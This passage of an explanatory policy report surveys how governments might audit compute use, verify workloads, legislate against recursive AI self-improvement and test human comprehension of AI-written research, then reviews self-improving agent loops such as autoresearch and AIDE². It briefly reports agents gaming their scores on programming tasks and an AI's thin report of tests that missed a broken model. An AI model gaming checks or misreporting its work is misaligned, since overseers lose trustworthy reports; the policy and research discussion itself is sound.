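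Aguirre's rate limit is one such addition, because it would restrict how many AI researchers could work together and how fast. But his starting figure is high enough to allow a team of about 100,000, if each AI researcher used as much compute as one H100 provides. A regulator who wanted to slow a laboratory's self-improvement loop would need a much lower limit. The regulator would also need to decide when two groups of agents count as one system, because a company could otherwise run ten groups, each under the limit, and let them share results through ordinary files.

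Another approach limits the share of its compute that a company can use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts this share from 66% to 20% and uses more than half of its compute to serve customers. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and, for research, the code and data. It would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the result.

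The logs are designed to record chains of automated work. When an agent starts a research job, the entry for that job must identify the agent, and the agent's entry must point to the jobs it launched. An auditor could in principle trace a training run back through several agents to the person or program that began it. A regulator would need this kind of record to find a self-improvement loop inside a company with millions of jobs.

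Dean and Larsen expect companies to look for ways around the system. Companies might do research on compute that isn't included in the accounts, or classify capabilities research as safety research. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of the scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

A limit on the share also weakens as a company grows. The company that cuts its research from 66% to 20% of 100,000 chips goes from 66,000 research chips to 20,000. If it later expands to 330,000 chips, 20% gives it 66,000 again. For the limit to last, the regulator has to restrict the total as well or keep lowering the percentage. The quarterly reviews in California's bill of December 2026 would give officials a chance to lower it.

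Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues with what he calls medium confidence that nearly every limit on AI research needs audited accounts of this sort. He includes rules that don't mention compute, such as a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model internally, which is also in the California bill. A company could appear to observe the delay while running the new model on unmonitored chips, and only an account of all its chips would rule that out.

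These accounts make compute rules more like technique rules, because the auditor has to decide whether a job advances AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define this precisely. Chips are easy to count, which is a reason to prefer compute rules, but it is a weaker reason once the rule depends on what the chips are doing.

Workload checks would test whether a company is truthfully reporting how it uses its compute. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network inside a data centre and capture evidence of what passes between the machines. The operator also commits to a record of its work that it can't later alter without detection. Inspectors pick entries at random and rerun those computations on isolated machines. If the results don't match, the record is false. Inspectors don't need to rerun everything, because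 if one entry in a hundred were false, a random sample of 500 would miss all the false entries less than 1% of the time.

Random sampling can't find work that never entered the record, so inspectors need other evidence that the record is complete. The network taps provide some. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines another possibility, checking a declared workload against the electric current supplied to the chip.

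Confirming that a data centre is doing no training at all may be easier than checking that a training run stays within an agreed size, though the size check would let some training continue. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that "inference-only" checks would establish that the monitored chips only run permitted models. Plan A puts these checks first. Lui supports work on them but warns against relying on them for everything.

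Inference-only checks would block a laboratory's self-improvement loop when it tries to train a successor. They would not by themselves stop agents from devising new algorithms or rewriting their own scaffolds, because neither changes a model's weights. The checks in the network-tap proposal could also confirm that a data centre runs only approved scaffolds, which would catch an agent that had rewritten its own.

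None of this equipment is ready for general use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. Workload checks would let them reopen for permitted uses while the pause continued.

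## The case for prohibiting the technique, and whether a law can define it

Auditors need a working definition of AI research to sort a company's computing jobs into those that advance AI and those that don't. If that definition is vague, regulators can still enforce a compute rule by counting chips. A ban on the technique has no such fallback, so legislators have to describe self-improvement precisely enough for engineers to know what they must stop doing.

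### From a red line to bills

In 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on several "red lines" for AI at a meeting in Beijing, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes one of them: AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement also covered AI that creates new systems of similar or greater ability. Later in 2024, the campaign group ControlAI proposed a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, as part of *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

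The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned a similar aim into a draft agreement between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, but people could keep using current, safe AI. Scher and his co-authors thought in November 2025 that the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they saw no political will to do so.

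Both the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligence by September 2026, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the American bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which the bill's summary defines as those trained using 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

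Sen. Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill also bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and this clause matters most for self-improvement. Reason reports that the bill lists six such characteristics, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), is a system's ability to modify its own functions.

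Representative Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act deals with self-improvement more directly. It would ban the activity until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves it, which makes the ban a licensing scheme with prohibition as the default. Stan, citing a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC, reports that the new agency would also license the training and deployment of models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report straight to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI, rather than on requests from AI executives.

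The British bill targets superintelligence rather than self-improvement. Its sponsor told fellow legislators that such a system "would amount to a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

In late September, several heads of state also published a non-binding statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. By his account, the leaders recognised that companies cannot manage the risks alone. He also repeated a demand by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe.

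None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Casar is already planning for the next one. He posted "Ban RSI" on X in early November and then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement alone should be a priority and might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, so a later bill may reuse its wording.

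### Why ban the technique itself

Supporters of a ban can answer the laptop argument by pointing out how few companies are close to automating their own research. Khanna's agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each company has an office, a payroll, a bank and many employees who know what their colleagues are working on. An auditor inside such a company can watch its research without looking at anyone's home computer.

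The ban would also take effect at the stage where supporters think the danger arises. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026. They also quote Dario Amodei saying that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A rule that applies only once there is a product would not cover this work, and a limit on chips would slow it without singling it out from the company's other work.

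Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their support weakens the claim that only outsiders who misunderstand the technology want a ban, though it doesn't show that the bill is well written.

A ban should deter companies more than hobbyists, because a company would need its investors, lawyers and engineers to go along with breaking the law, and any of them could report it. *If Anyone Builds It* extends this argument to research, claiming that a law against publishing clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and that police and intelligence agencies could handle the rest.

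This figure has no evidence behind it, and the argument depends heavily on it. Suppose that 200,000 people worldwide could do useful research of this kind. A ban that deterred 99.9% of them would leave 200 for the police to find, while one that deterred 95% would leave 10,000. Those who carried on would also tend to be the most determined, and a domestic law does not deter a foreign government with a secret laboratory.

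The case for deterrence doesn't depend on so high a number, though. A ban would remove the salaries, grants, conferences and journals that support most research, so those who continued would work more slowly and with less help. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network, but it also expects research to slow immensely if the authorities tracked such networks down.

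#### Restricting research as well

Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research because better algorithms can undo a limit on hardware. Suppose a government caps training at 10^27 operations, and a researcher then publishes a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing. A company that stays within the cap can now build what would previously have taken 10^28 operations. A few more discoveries of that size could bring dangerous training within reach of people whose chips aren't on any register.

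If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a single 2017 paper that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips and so began the boom in language models. It also admits that nobody knows how many more such breakthroughs AI would need before it could build its own smarter successors. Scher and his co-authors likewise worry that new development methods could weaken their agreement.

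The argument for restricting research on algorithms also supports restricting recursive self-improvement. A laboratory that uses AI to improve AI is trying to find better algorithms, and the AI may find them faster than people would. Better algorithms make chip limits less effective, because developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability. A government that relies on those limits therefore has a reason to restrict the technique even if it doesn't expect the process to run out of control.

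A ban would have serious drawbacks. A method that trains a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips can do the same for a model that reads X-rays, and a censor can't easily suppress one use and keep the other. Restrictions on publication would also face free-speech challenges in the United States, and inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as machines to verify compliance. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a few percent chance of causing disaster could reasonably consider these drawbacks too great, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect it to kill everyone, consider them small.

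Other critics accept the danger but object to a country acting alone. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Roll Call notes that he had earlier called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents. If an American ban only delayed the technique by a year, because Chinese laboratories then ran the same loops, whether the ban was worthwhile would depend on what people did with that year.

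### Five cases

A definition has to sort real activities into those that the law forbids and those that it allows. These five run from the most harmless to the most worrying:

1. The email-sorting agent edits its own instruction file overnight.
2. An agent spends the night running experiments on a single chip. It changes the training code of a small model and keeps the changes that help.
3. At an AI company, a model writes faster low-level code for the company's chips. An engineer checks that the results are unchanged and starts using it, so the next model costs less to train.
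4. A model writes much of the training code for the company's next model, and people review it before the company uses it.
5. AI agents at the company choose the experiments, write the code, launch the training runs and build the next model, and nobody supervises them.

The table shows how four wordings apply to these cases. A legislator could borrow Anthropic's definition, an AI system that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor, though it isn't a legal proposal.

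| Case | Khanna's summary | Sanders and Casar's precursor clause | IDAIS red line | Anthropic's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits its instructions | Unclear | Banned | Banned, unless permission in advance is enough | Allowed |
| Experiments on one chip | Allowed, unless the results go back into the agent | Banned | Allowed, unless the results go back into the agent | Allowed |
| AI-written chip code | Probably allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
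| AI-written training code with review | Unclear | Banned | Allowed, if the approval is genuine | Allowed |
| Unsupervised laboratory loop | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

All four wordings cover the unsupervised laboratory loop, so legislators can describe what they fear most. They have more difficulty with cases that resemble it.

Sanders and Casar's clause can't separate the cases because it covers what a system can do, regardless of how it is used. If the same frontier model writes the chip code, the training code and the next email rule, and can automate AI research, the bill bans it in every case. According to Reason, the ban applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, inside a company or outside it. An agent built on a weaker model might fall outside the clause on research, but if it rewrites its own instructions, it could still count as modifying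 its own functions.

Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, because it doesn't qualify the word "automate". "Greatly" applies only to "accelerate". The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

Schlangen's reading of the text seems right, but the sponsors may not regard its breadth as a mistake. They want to pause advanced AI, and a clause that covers current frontier models does that. But that breadth is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and with his hopes for medical breakthroughs. The clause would also cover the woman with her email. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so a court might well acquit her, but she would still possess a system that the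 law forbids.

Khanna's summary focuses on the activity, which exempts more of the harmless cases. The chip code makes training cheaper without improving the model that wrote it, at least until the company trains a successor. The reviewed training code is harder to classify. It improves the next model, which will write the code for the one after that, so a prosecutor could call the whole sequence recursive self-improvement. The company could answer that its engineers made the improvement using a tool. It is unclear from the published summary who would be right.

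The IDAIS wording handles this case better because it makes human involvement the test. A company could comply by withholding permissions, for example by preventing agents from starting a training run until a named person signs off. The red line requires "assistance" as well as approval, so a signature alone would not be enough. On that reading, the email agent breaks the rule because its owner approved the general plan but did not assist with any of the thirty versions that followed after she went to bed.

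### Drawing a narrower line

A ban can also target the outcome, as the bans on superintelligence do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The Sanders bill has a similar clause. A lawyer's essay on LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, explains that such a definition can't work alone because a court could be sure that a system meets it only after the system had destroyed humanity.

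The essay argues that nuclear treaties avoid this problem by setting limits on things that inspectors can measure before anyone builds a weapon. Eight kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium counts as a significant quantity, whatever its owner plans to do with it. The author wants AI law to specify dangerous capabilities as precisely and to hold developers liable when a system has them, regardless of intent. If nobody specifies those capabilities, she expects policymakers to settle for limits on compute and company lawyers to find ways around them.

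The draft treaty partly meets her objection with a legal presumption that any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence. A prosecutor would then need to prove only that the developer had exceeded the limits, not what the finished system could have done. The ban would depend less on how the treaty defines superintelligence and more on whether its limits are set correctly.

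One candidate for a self-improvement equivalent of the 25-kilogram threshold is the amount of research that AI completes without human review. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request companies' estimates of this amount and the methods behind them. Rep. Whitesides's office says that federal tests before a model's release would also have to measure its ability to do AI research autonomously. A later law could use several years of such data to set its threshold.

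The plutonium threshold works because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs, but nobody knows what share of unreviewed research would let a self-improvement loop run out of control, or whether the share is the right thing to measure. A laboratory that hands 30% of its work to AI, including the design of its safety tests, could be at greater risk than one that hands over 80% but keeps the important decisions.

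Researchers who take the risk seriously share these doubts. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, who asked 25 AI researchers about automated AI research. Fourteen ranked it as a serious or primary risk from AI, but participants were sceptical that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. A sample of 25 is too small to show what the field as a whole believes, but the difficulty is real. A ban on agents that edit their own source code is concrete, yet a laboratory could comply with it while its agents designed an entirely new model.

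The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has begun a project on where to draw the line between routine AI development and true self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson looks for ways to tell the two apart and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The focus on configurations suits the five cases, because the same model can write chip code under an engineer's supervision or run a laboratory alone. The two uses differ in the model's permissions, the scale of the work and the people around it.

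### Testing whether people still understand the research

A rule that depends on human approval works only if the approver understands what they are approving. An engineer could let a team of agents rewrite her company's training code over a weekend, then approve 40,000 lines she hasn't read on Monday because all the tests pass. The company could truthfully report that a person signed off on the work. Bodkin and colleagues consider this kind of approval meaningless and propose "comprehension audits" to check whether the people responsible for AI research understand it.

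An independent auditor follows a laboratory's work and picks out an important contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Even if the contribution includes the output of hundreds of agents, the people who directed the agents and accepted the results are responsible for all of it. The auditor studies the work, then questions those people in a meeting like a doctoral oral exam. They must answer without help from AI.

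Someone on the team must understand each key aspect, but no single person has to know everything. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. The auditor doesn't expect anyone to explain why the model's weights produce a particular behaviour, because the industry as a whole can't do that.

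If the team fails, it must stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. In the engineer's case, the auditor might ask why the agents changed the order of the training data. If she doesn't know, the new code stays on hold until someone can explain the change.

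Some evidence suggests that human understanding is already declining. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task when the model completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. The person can do all of that without understanding the result. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he and his colleagues increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on, adding, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues also found that, in leading open-source AI projects, code output had risen while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. This is weaker evidence, since a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting on it.

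Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding more directly, in experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average AI did not make them much more efficient. Experts who have worked on the same system for years may lose less understanding than learners do.

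Unlike most technique rules, comprehension audits separate reviewed training code from an unsupervised loop without defining self-improvement. A laboratory could automate as much as it liked, as long as its staff still understood the work. This would limit the speed of research to the speed at which people learn, which is roughly what many supporters of a ban want. Khanna's bill would already put auditors inside the laboratories, and they could conduct these audits.

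An audit can still miss flaws. A team could prepare by having a model explain the work, and then repeat an explanation that leaves out a flaw the model had introduced. An error in the weights could also pass, because nobody has to explain the weights. Auditors examine only a sample of contributions, so a laboratory that produces thousands a month might release a bad one before anybody asks about it. Bodkin and colleagues see the audits as a complement to technical controls on AI agents. The proposal is untested in AI laboratories, but a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues gives it some support. They found that people who felt accountable for a decision checked an automated system's output more carefully.

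### Wordings that would spare the laptop

The simplest way to exempt the email agent is to limit the law to certain companies. Khanna's agency would focus on four, and California's bill of December 2026 would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. Neither would affect a hobbyist. But a list of companies goes out of date, because it omits new firms until officials add them. It could also miss a contractor that runs the loop outside the laboratory and sells the resulting code back. A foreign laboratory could ignore the law altogether.

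A threshold for training compute adapts better to newcomers. The Sanders bill's pause begins at 10^25 operations, which would take a single H100 about 300 years at full speed, so someone experimenting overnight with one chip would not reach it. Josh Hawley's earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets a threshold ten times higher. Under it, according to Congress Docket, which summarises federal bills, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition for Congress to approve, which would let officials adjust the rule as algorithms improve.

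To exempt the laptop, the Sanders bill would have to apply the same threshold to its precursor clause. It would also have to make clear that editing an agent's instructions doesn't count as developing the underlying model. Otherwise the woman could break the law by connecting her agent to a frontier model over the internet. But this exemption would also allow a laboratory to spend months improving its research agents' scaffolds without training anything. A training threshold would also miss a dangerous model if better algorithms let a developer train it below the threshold.

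Legislators could instead follow Anthropic's definition and forbid an AI system from building its own successor without human direction. This ban would not cover the email agent or the one-chip experiments. But because the definition applies only to a "fully" autonomous process, a company could carry on if one engineer still chose between two training plans that the agents had written. Two models that took turns designing each other might also fall outside the ban, since neither would be building its own successor.

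Combining a compute threshold with a rule about the technique would leave fewer gaps. The law could forbid any developer above the threshold to use AI-written research in a new model unless the responsible staff can explain it, and could count changes to the scaffold as part of that research. It would not cover the woman with the laptop, because she trains nothing at that scale. In a laboratory, it would allow the reviewed training code if the reviewers had understood it, and would ban the unsupervised loop.

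Even this wording would not cover a dangerous loop that ran entirely below the threshold on someone else's published model. The exemption for laptops is safe only while the loops people can run on them stay weak.

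## What self-improving loops on small computers have achieved

Self-improving loops on small computers have made real gains on tasks with a clear numerical score, such as fixing software bugs or speeding up the training of a small model. They have done much worse at open-ended research. Most of the well-documented loops relied on a model in a company's data centre, so the small computer ran only part of the loop.

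### One loop, step by step

The email-sorting agent repeats one cycle all night. It proposes a change to its instructions, sorts the fifty old messages again, and keeps the change only if more of its choices match the woman's than under the best version so far. The night might go like this:

| Version | Proposed change | Matches out of 50 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31 | |
| 1 | Treat invoices as urgent | 36 | Keep |
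| 2 | Archive anything with an "unsubscribe" link | 33 | Discard |
| 3 | Put messages from her manager first | 41 | Keep |
| 4 | Check how she filed the sender's earlier messages | 45 | Keep |
| 5 to 11 | Various | 41 to 45 | Discard |
| 12 | File travel receipts with invoices | 46 | Keep |
| 13 to 30 | Various | 40 to 46 | Discard |

The first four attempts add 14 matches, and the next 26 add one. The score levels off because of the test. Suppose the old messages include four pairs of nearly identical receipts, and the woman filed one of each pair under "work" and the other under "home". A general rule files both receipts in a pair the same way and gets one wrong, so it can't score more than 46. The agent could still reach 50 by adding instructions about those particular receipts, but they wouldn't help with tomorrow's email. To detect such instructions, the woman could hold back some messages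 from the agent and test each version on those as well.

*An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, an online tutorial, teaches readers to build a self-improving loop, with a judge and a memory, that runs on a laptop for less than a dollar.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers had built more ambitious versions before 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces a line of agents that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that raise their scores. The Self-Taught Optimizer rewrote only a scaffold for improving programs, while Gödel Agent could rewrite an agent's whole codebase.

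In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison gave an agent basic coding tools and let it edit its own code. Its success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The same agent solved the problems and made the edits, so a version that was better at coding might also write better edits in the next round. The researchers hoped the gains would compound.

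Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that also edits its own code but saves an archive of versions, so later edits can start from versions other than the current best. Bouchard's *Your AI Can Improve Itself — Or Fool You* reports that the agent went from solving 20% of SWE-bench problems to 50%. Its edits added a step to check its own fixes, a memory of past errors and a way to compare several solutions.

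These gains are large, but both agents had a lot of room to improve. Robeyns and his co-authors started with an agent that had only basic tools, and an experienced engineer might have made many of the additions Bouchard lists. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used benchmark scores to choose which versions to keep, and scores on a benchmark used this way tend to overstate how much an agent has improved at other work.

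### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program that applies the loop to training a language model. An agent edits a small model's training code and tests each edit with a five-minute training run (Karpathy, 2026). The user writes only a text file of instructions.

The program needs a single GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training. A guide on skills.sh explains how to run a version for Macs. The training runs on the Mac, but the agent is a product such as Claude Code or Codex, which normally calls a model in a data centre.

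Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left his agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Bouchard reports that Shopify's chief executive tried the program too and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments overnight.

In a second round, the agent cut the time needed to train a model comparable to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 1.8 hours to 1.65. This gain of about 8% was slightly smaller than the first, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that some of the second gain came from new code for the model's architecture, not just adjusted settings. But he had told the agent to look for ideas in an existing project, so that project's contributors deserve some of the credit.

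Autoresearch isn't fully recursive, because the small model it improves is much too weak to replace the agent that runs the experiments. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) comes closer by adding an outer loop that reads the code and records of the inner loop, looks for bottlenecks, and writes new search methods for it.

Companies have adopted similar methods with far more hardware. Amazon said in a press release that the start-up Recursive's automated research system beat a leaderboard record that people had spent two years improving. Recursive is now buying cloud computing from Amazon to run many such loops at once, so its future results will be weak evidence of what a laptop can do.

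### AIDE² and the test of compounding

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, ran one of the most careful tests of a self-improving scaffold. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code on a fixed set of AI engineering tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold, tries the new version on every task, and keeps it if the average score rises.

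Two precautions make the scores more trustworthy. The final scores come from data that the research agent never sees. Every version also gets the same dollar budget for each task, so none can win just by using more computing power.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's engineers had spent two years developing their own agent, which scored 0.749, so about three-fifths of the gain only caught up with existing engineering and the rest went beyond it. Two further runs also made progress, but kept only two and four rewrites.

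The rewrites mainly changed how the agent searched and what it kept from earlier attempts. The original agent nearly always built on its highest-scoring attempt, and it sent the model a full history of its work each time. The final version switches strategies when one stops producing improvements, and it sends a short summary instead of the full history. On the four outside benchmarks, the summary made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

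The improvements carried over to other work. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four of those benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a task unlike any in the loop. However, a version from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four. The final agent also cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks. It raised its measured score without a matching real improvement in 32% of cases, down from 55%.

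During the main run, however, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting. To test whether improvements would compound, Srikanth and colleagues put one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop. They ran it and the engineers' agent three times each, for 50 steps per run. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to confirm this.

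This result matters most for fears of a runaway loop, which would require each improved agent to be better at making the next one. The test found no clear difference in that ability, but it did not rule one out. Both averages were also close to the 0.778 that the original run had reached, so the tasks may leave little room for higher scores.

AIDE² is a small loop in that it changes only the scaffold, but it would be expensive for a hobbyist to run. Its outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the agents it tested used Gemini 3 Flash, and both models run in data centres. Srikanth and colleagues say the further runs needed for a firm answer would be prohibitively costly, even for a company.

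### Hosted and local models

A company can cut off an agent that uses a model hosted in its data centre, but not one that uses a local model, stored on the user's own computer. Local models improved quickly during 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August, has 27 billion weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, considers that an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop. A compressed copy takes up about 17 gigabytes. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen 3.8 27B beat Qwen 3.7-Plus, a hosted model that was among the company's strongest in May.

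The model also did well in outside tests. Willison (2026) reports that it scored 52 on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's hosted models. The model was one point behind an open-weight DeepSeek model with about 60 times as many weights.

In November 2026, Willison tried an example from a new paper, which had found that frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, could read and modify another model's raw weights. He ran the example on his laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B and found that Qwen could interpret weights too. A local agent that could reliably edit weights might improve a model without training it, but interpreting weights in one example is far from reliably editing the billions of weights in a useful language model.

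Local models can also handle the repeated steps that a loop requires. Willison ran Ornith-1.0, an open-weight coding model, on his own machine and found that it could competently search a codebase over many steps. He also quotes the programmer Georgi Gerganov, who had used the earlier Qwen 3.6 27B almost daily, though mostly for "small mundane tasks".

Their main weakness is speed. On a powerful desktop Mac, Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen 3.8 took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet, a hosted model, on some kinds of work, largely because it generated so much text before answering.

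Using a local agent instead of a hosted one would slow a loop considerably. Suppose each training run takes five minutes. A hosted agent that needs one minute to devise each change could complete 80 rounds in an eight-hour night, while a local agent that needs 17 minutes would complete about 22. At Karpathy's success rate of one in 35, the hosted agent would find about two improvements a night, and the local agent about two every three nights. The real gap could be larger, because a weaker model may propose worse changes and would have to share the computer's memory with the training run.

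Small loops can make local models more practical. Dan Woods, a programmer, wanted to run a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, which took up 209 gigabytes on disk, on a MacBook with 48 gigabytes of memory. According to Willison, Woods gave Claude a research paper on the problem and had it run 90 experiments in the style of autoresearch. The resulting program loads only the parts of the model needed for each token (a word or piece of a word). It produced more than five tokens a second, which is slow but usable.

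The loop's own tests also missed that heavy compression in Woods's first version had broken the model's ability to use tools, which an agent needs. Claude reported that the compression had not noticeably reduced the quality of the model's answers, but Willison thought its description of the tests was thin. Woods later discovered the problem and switched to lighter compression, and the speed fell to 4.36 tokens a second.

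### Why the scores stop rising

Woods found the flaw because he used the model for something the tests didn't cover, which is a check that a loop left to itself doesn't have. Bouchard had a similar problem with an agent that revised its own instructions for researching his articles. It got better at finding controversy on Twitter, but he wanted sources he trusted, so he had to add a firm rule to stop it.

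Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who evaluates the evaluator* that the quality of the test limits how far an agent can improve itself. In their experiments with a fixed test, long searches stalled. Once the agents were strong enough, they all got about the same score, so the scores no longer showed which edits helped.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a system that makes the test harder as its agents improve. It keeps its evaluator fixed for a while, then compares that evaluator with possible replacements on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. A replacement takes over only if it is clearly more accurate, and the system then discards the old evaluator's scores. The examples are meant to stop the evaluators from drifting towards a standard unrelated to real quality.

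Changing the evaluators delayed the stall. In one experiment, agents wrote research papers and four AI reviewers decided whether to accept them. With a fixed evaluator, the best agent got 21.8% of its papers accepted. With changing evaluators, the figure was 38.8% after a similar amount of computation, but continuing the search to about five times that amount raised it only to 40.5%. The results were weaker for mathematical proofs, where a hand-designed system still produced a greater number of fully correct solutions.

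Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the Red Queen method is also limited, because the fixed examples restrict what the evaluators can learn to measure. They have so far run only short searches, so longer ones might do better.

A small loop that has stalled may improve again if a programmer writes a new test or a stronger model finds improvements that an earlier one missed, but in both cases the help comes from outside the loop.

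### Agents on open-ended research

Much of AI research has no ready-made measure of success. A researcher has to choose a worthwhile question, decide what evidence would answer it and recognise when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and the researchers who had written the paper graded the agent's work.

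The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional money for computing and full internet access. They did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

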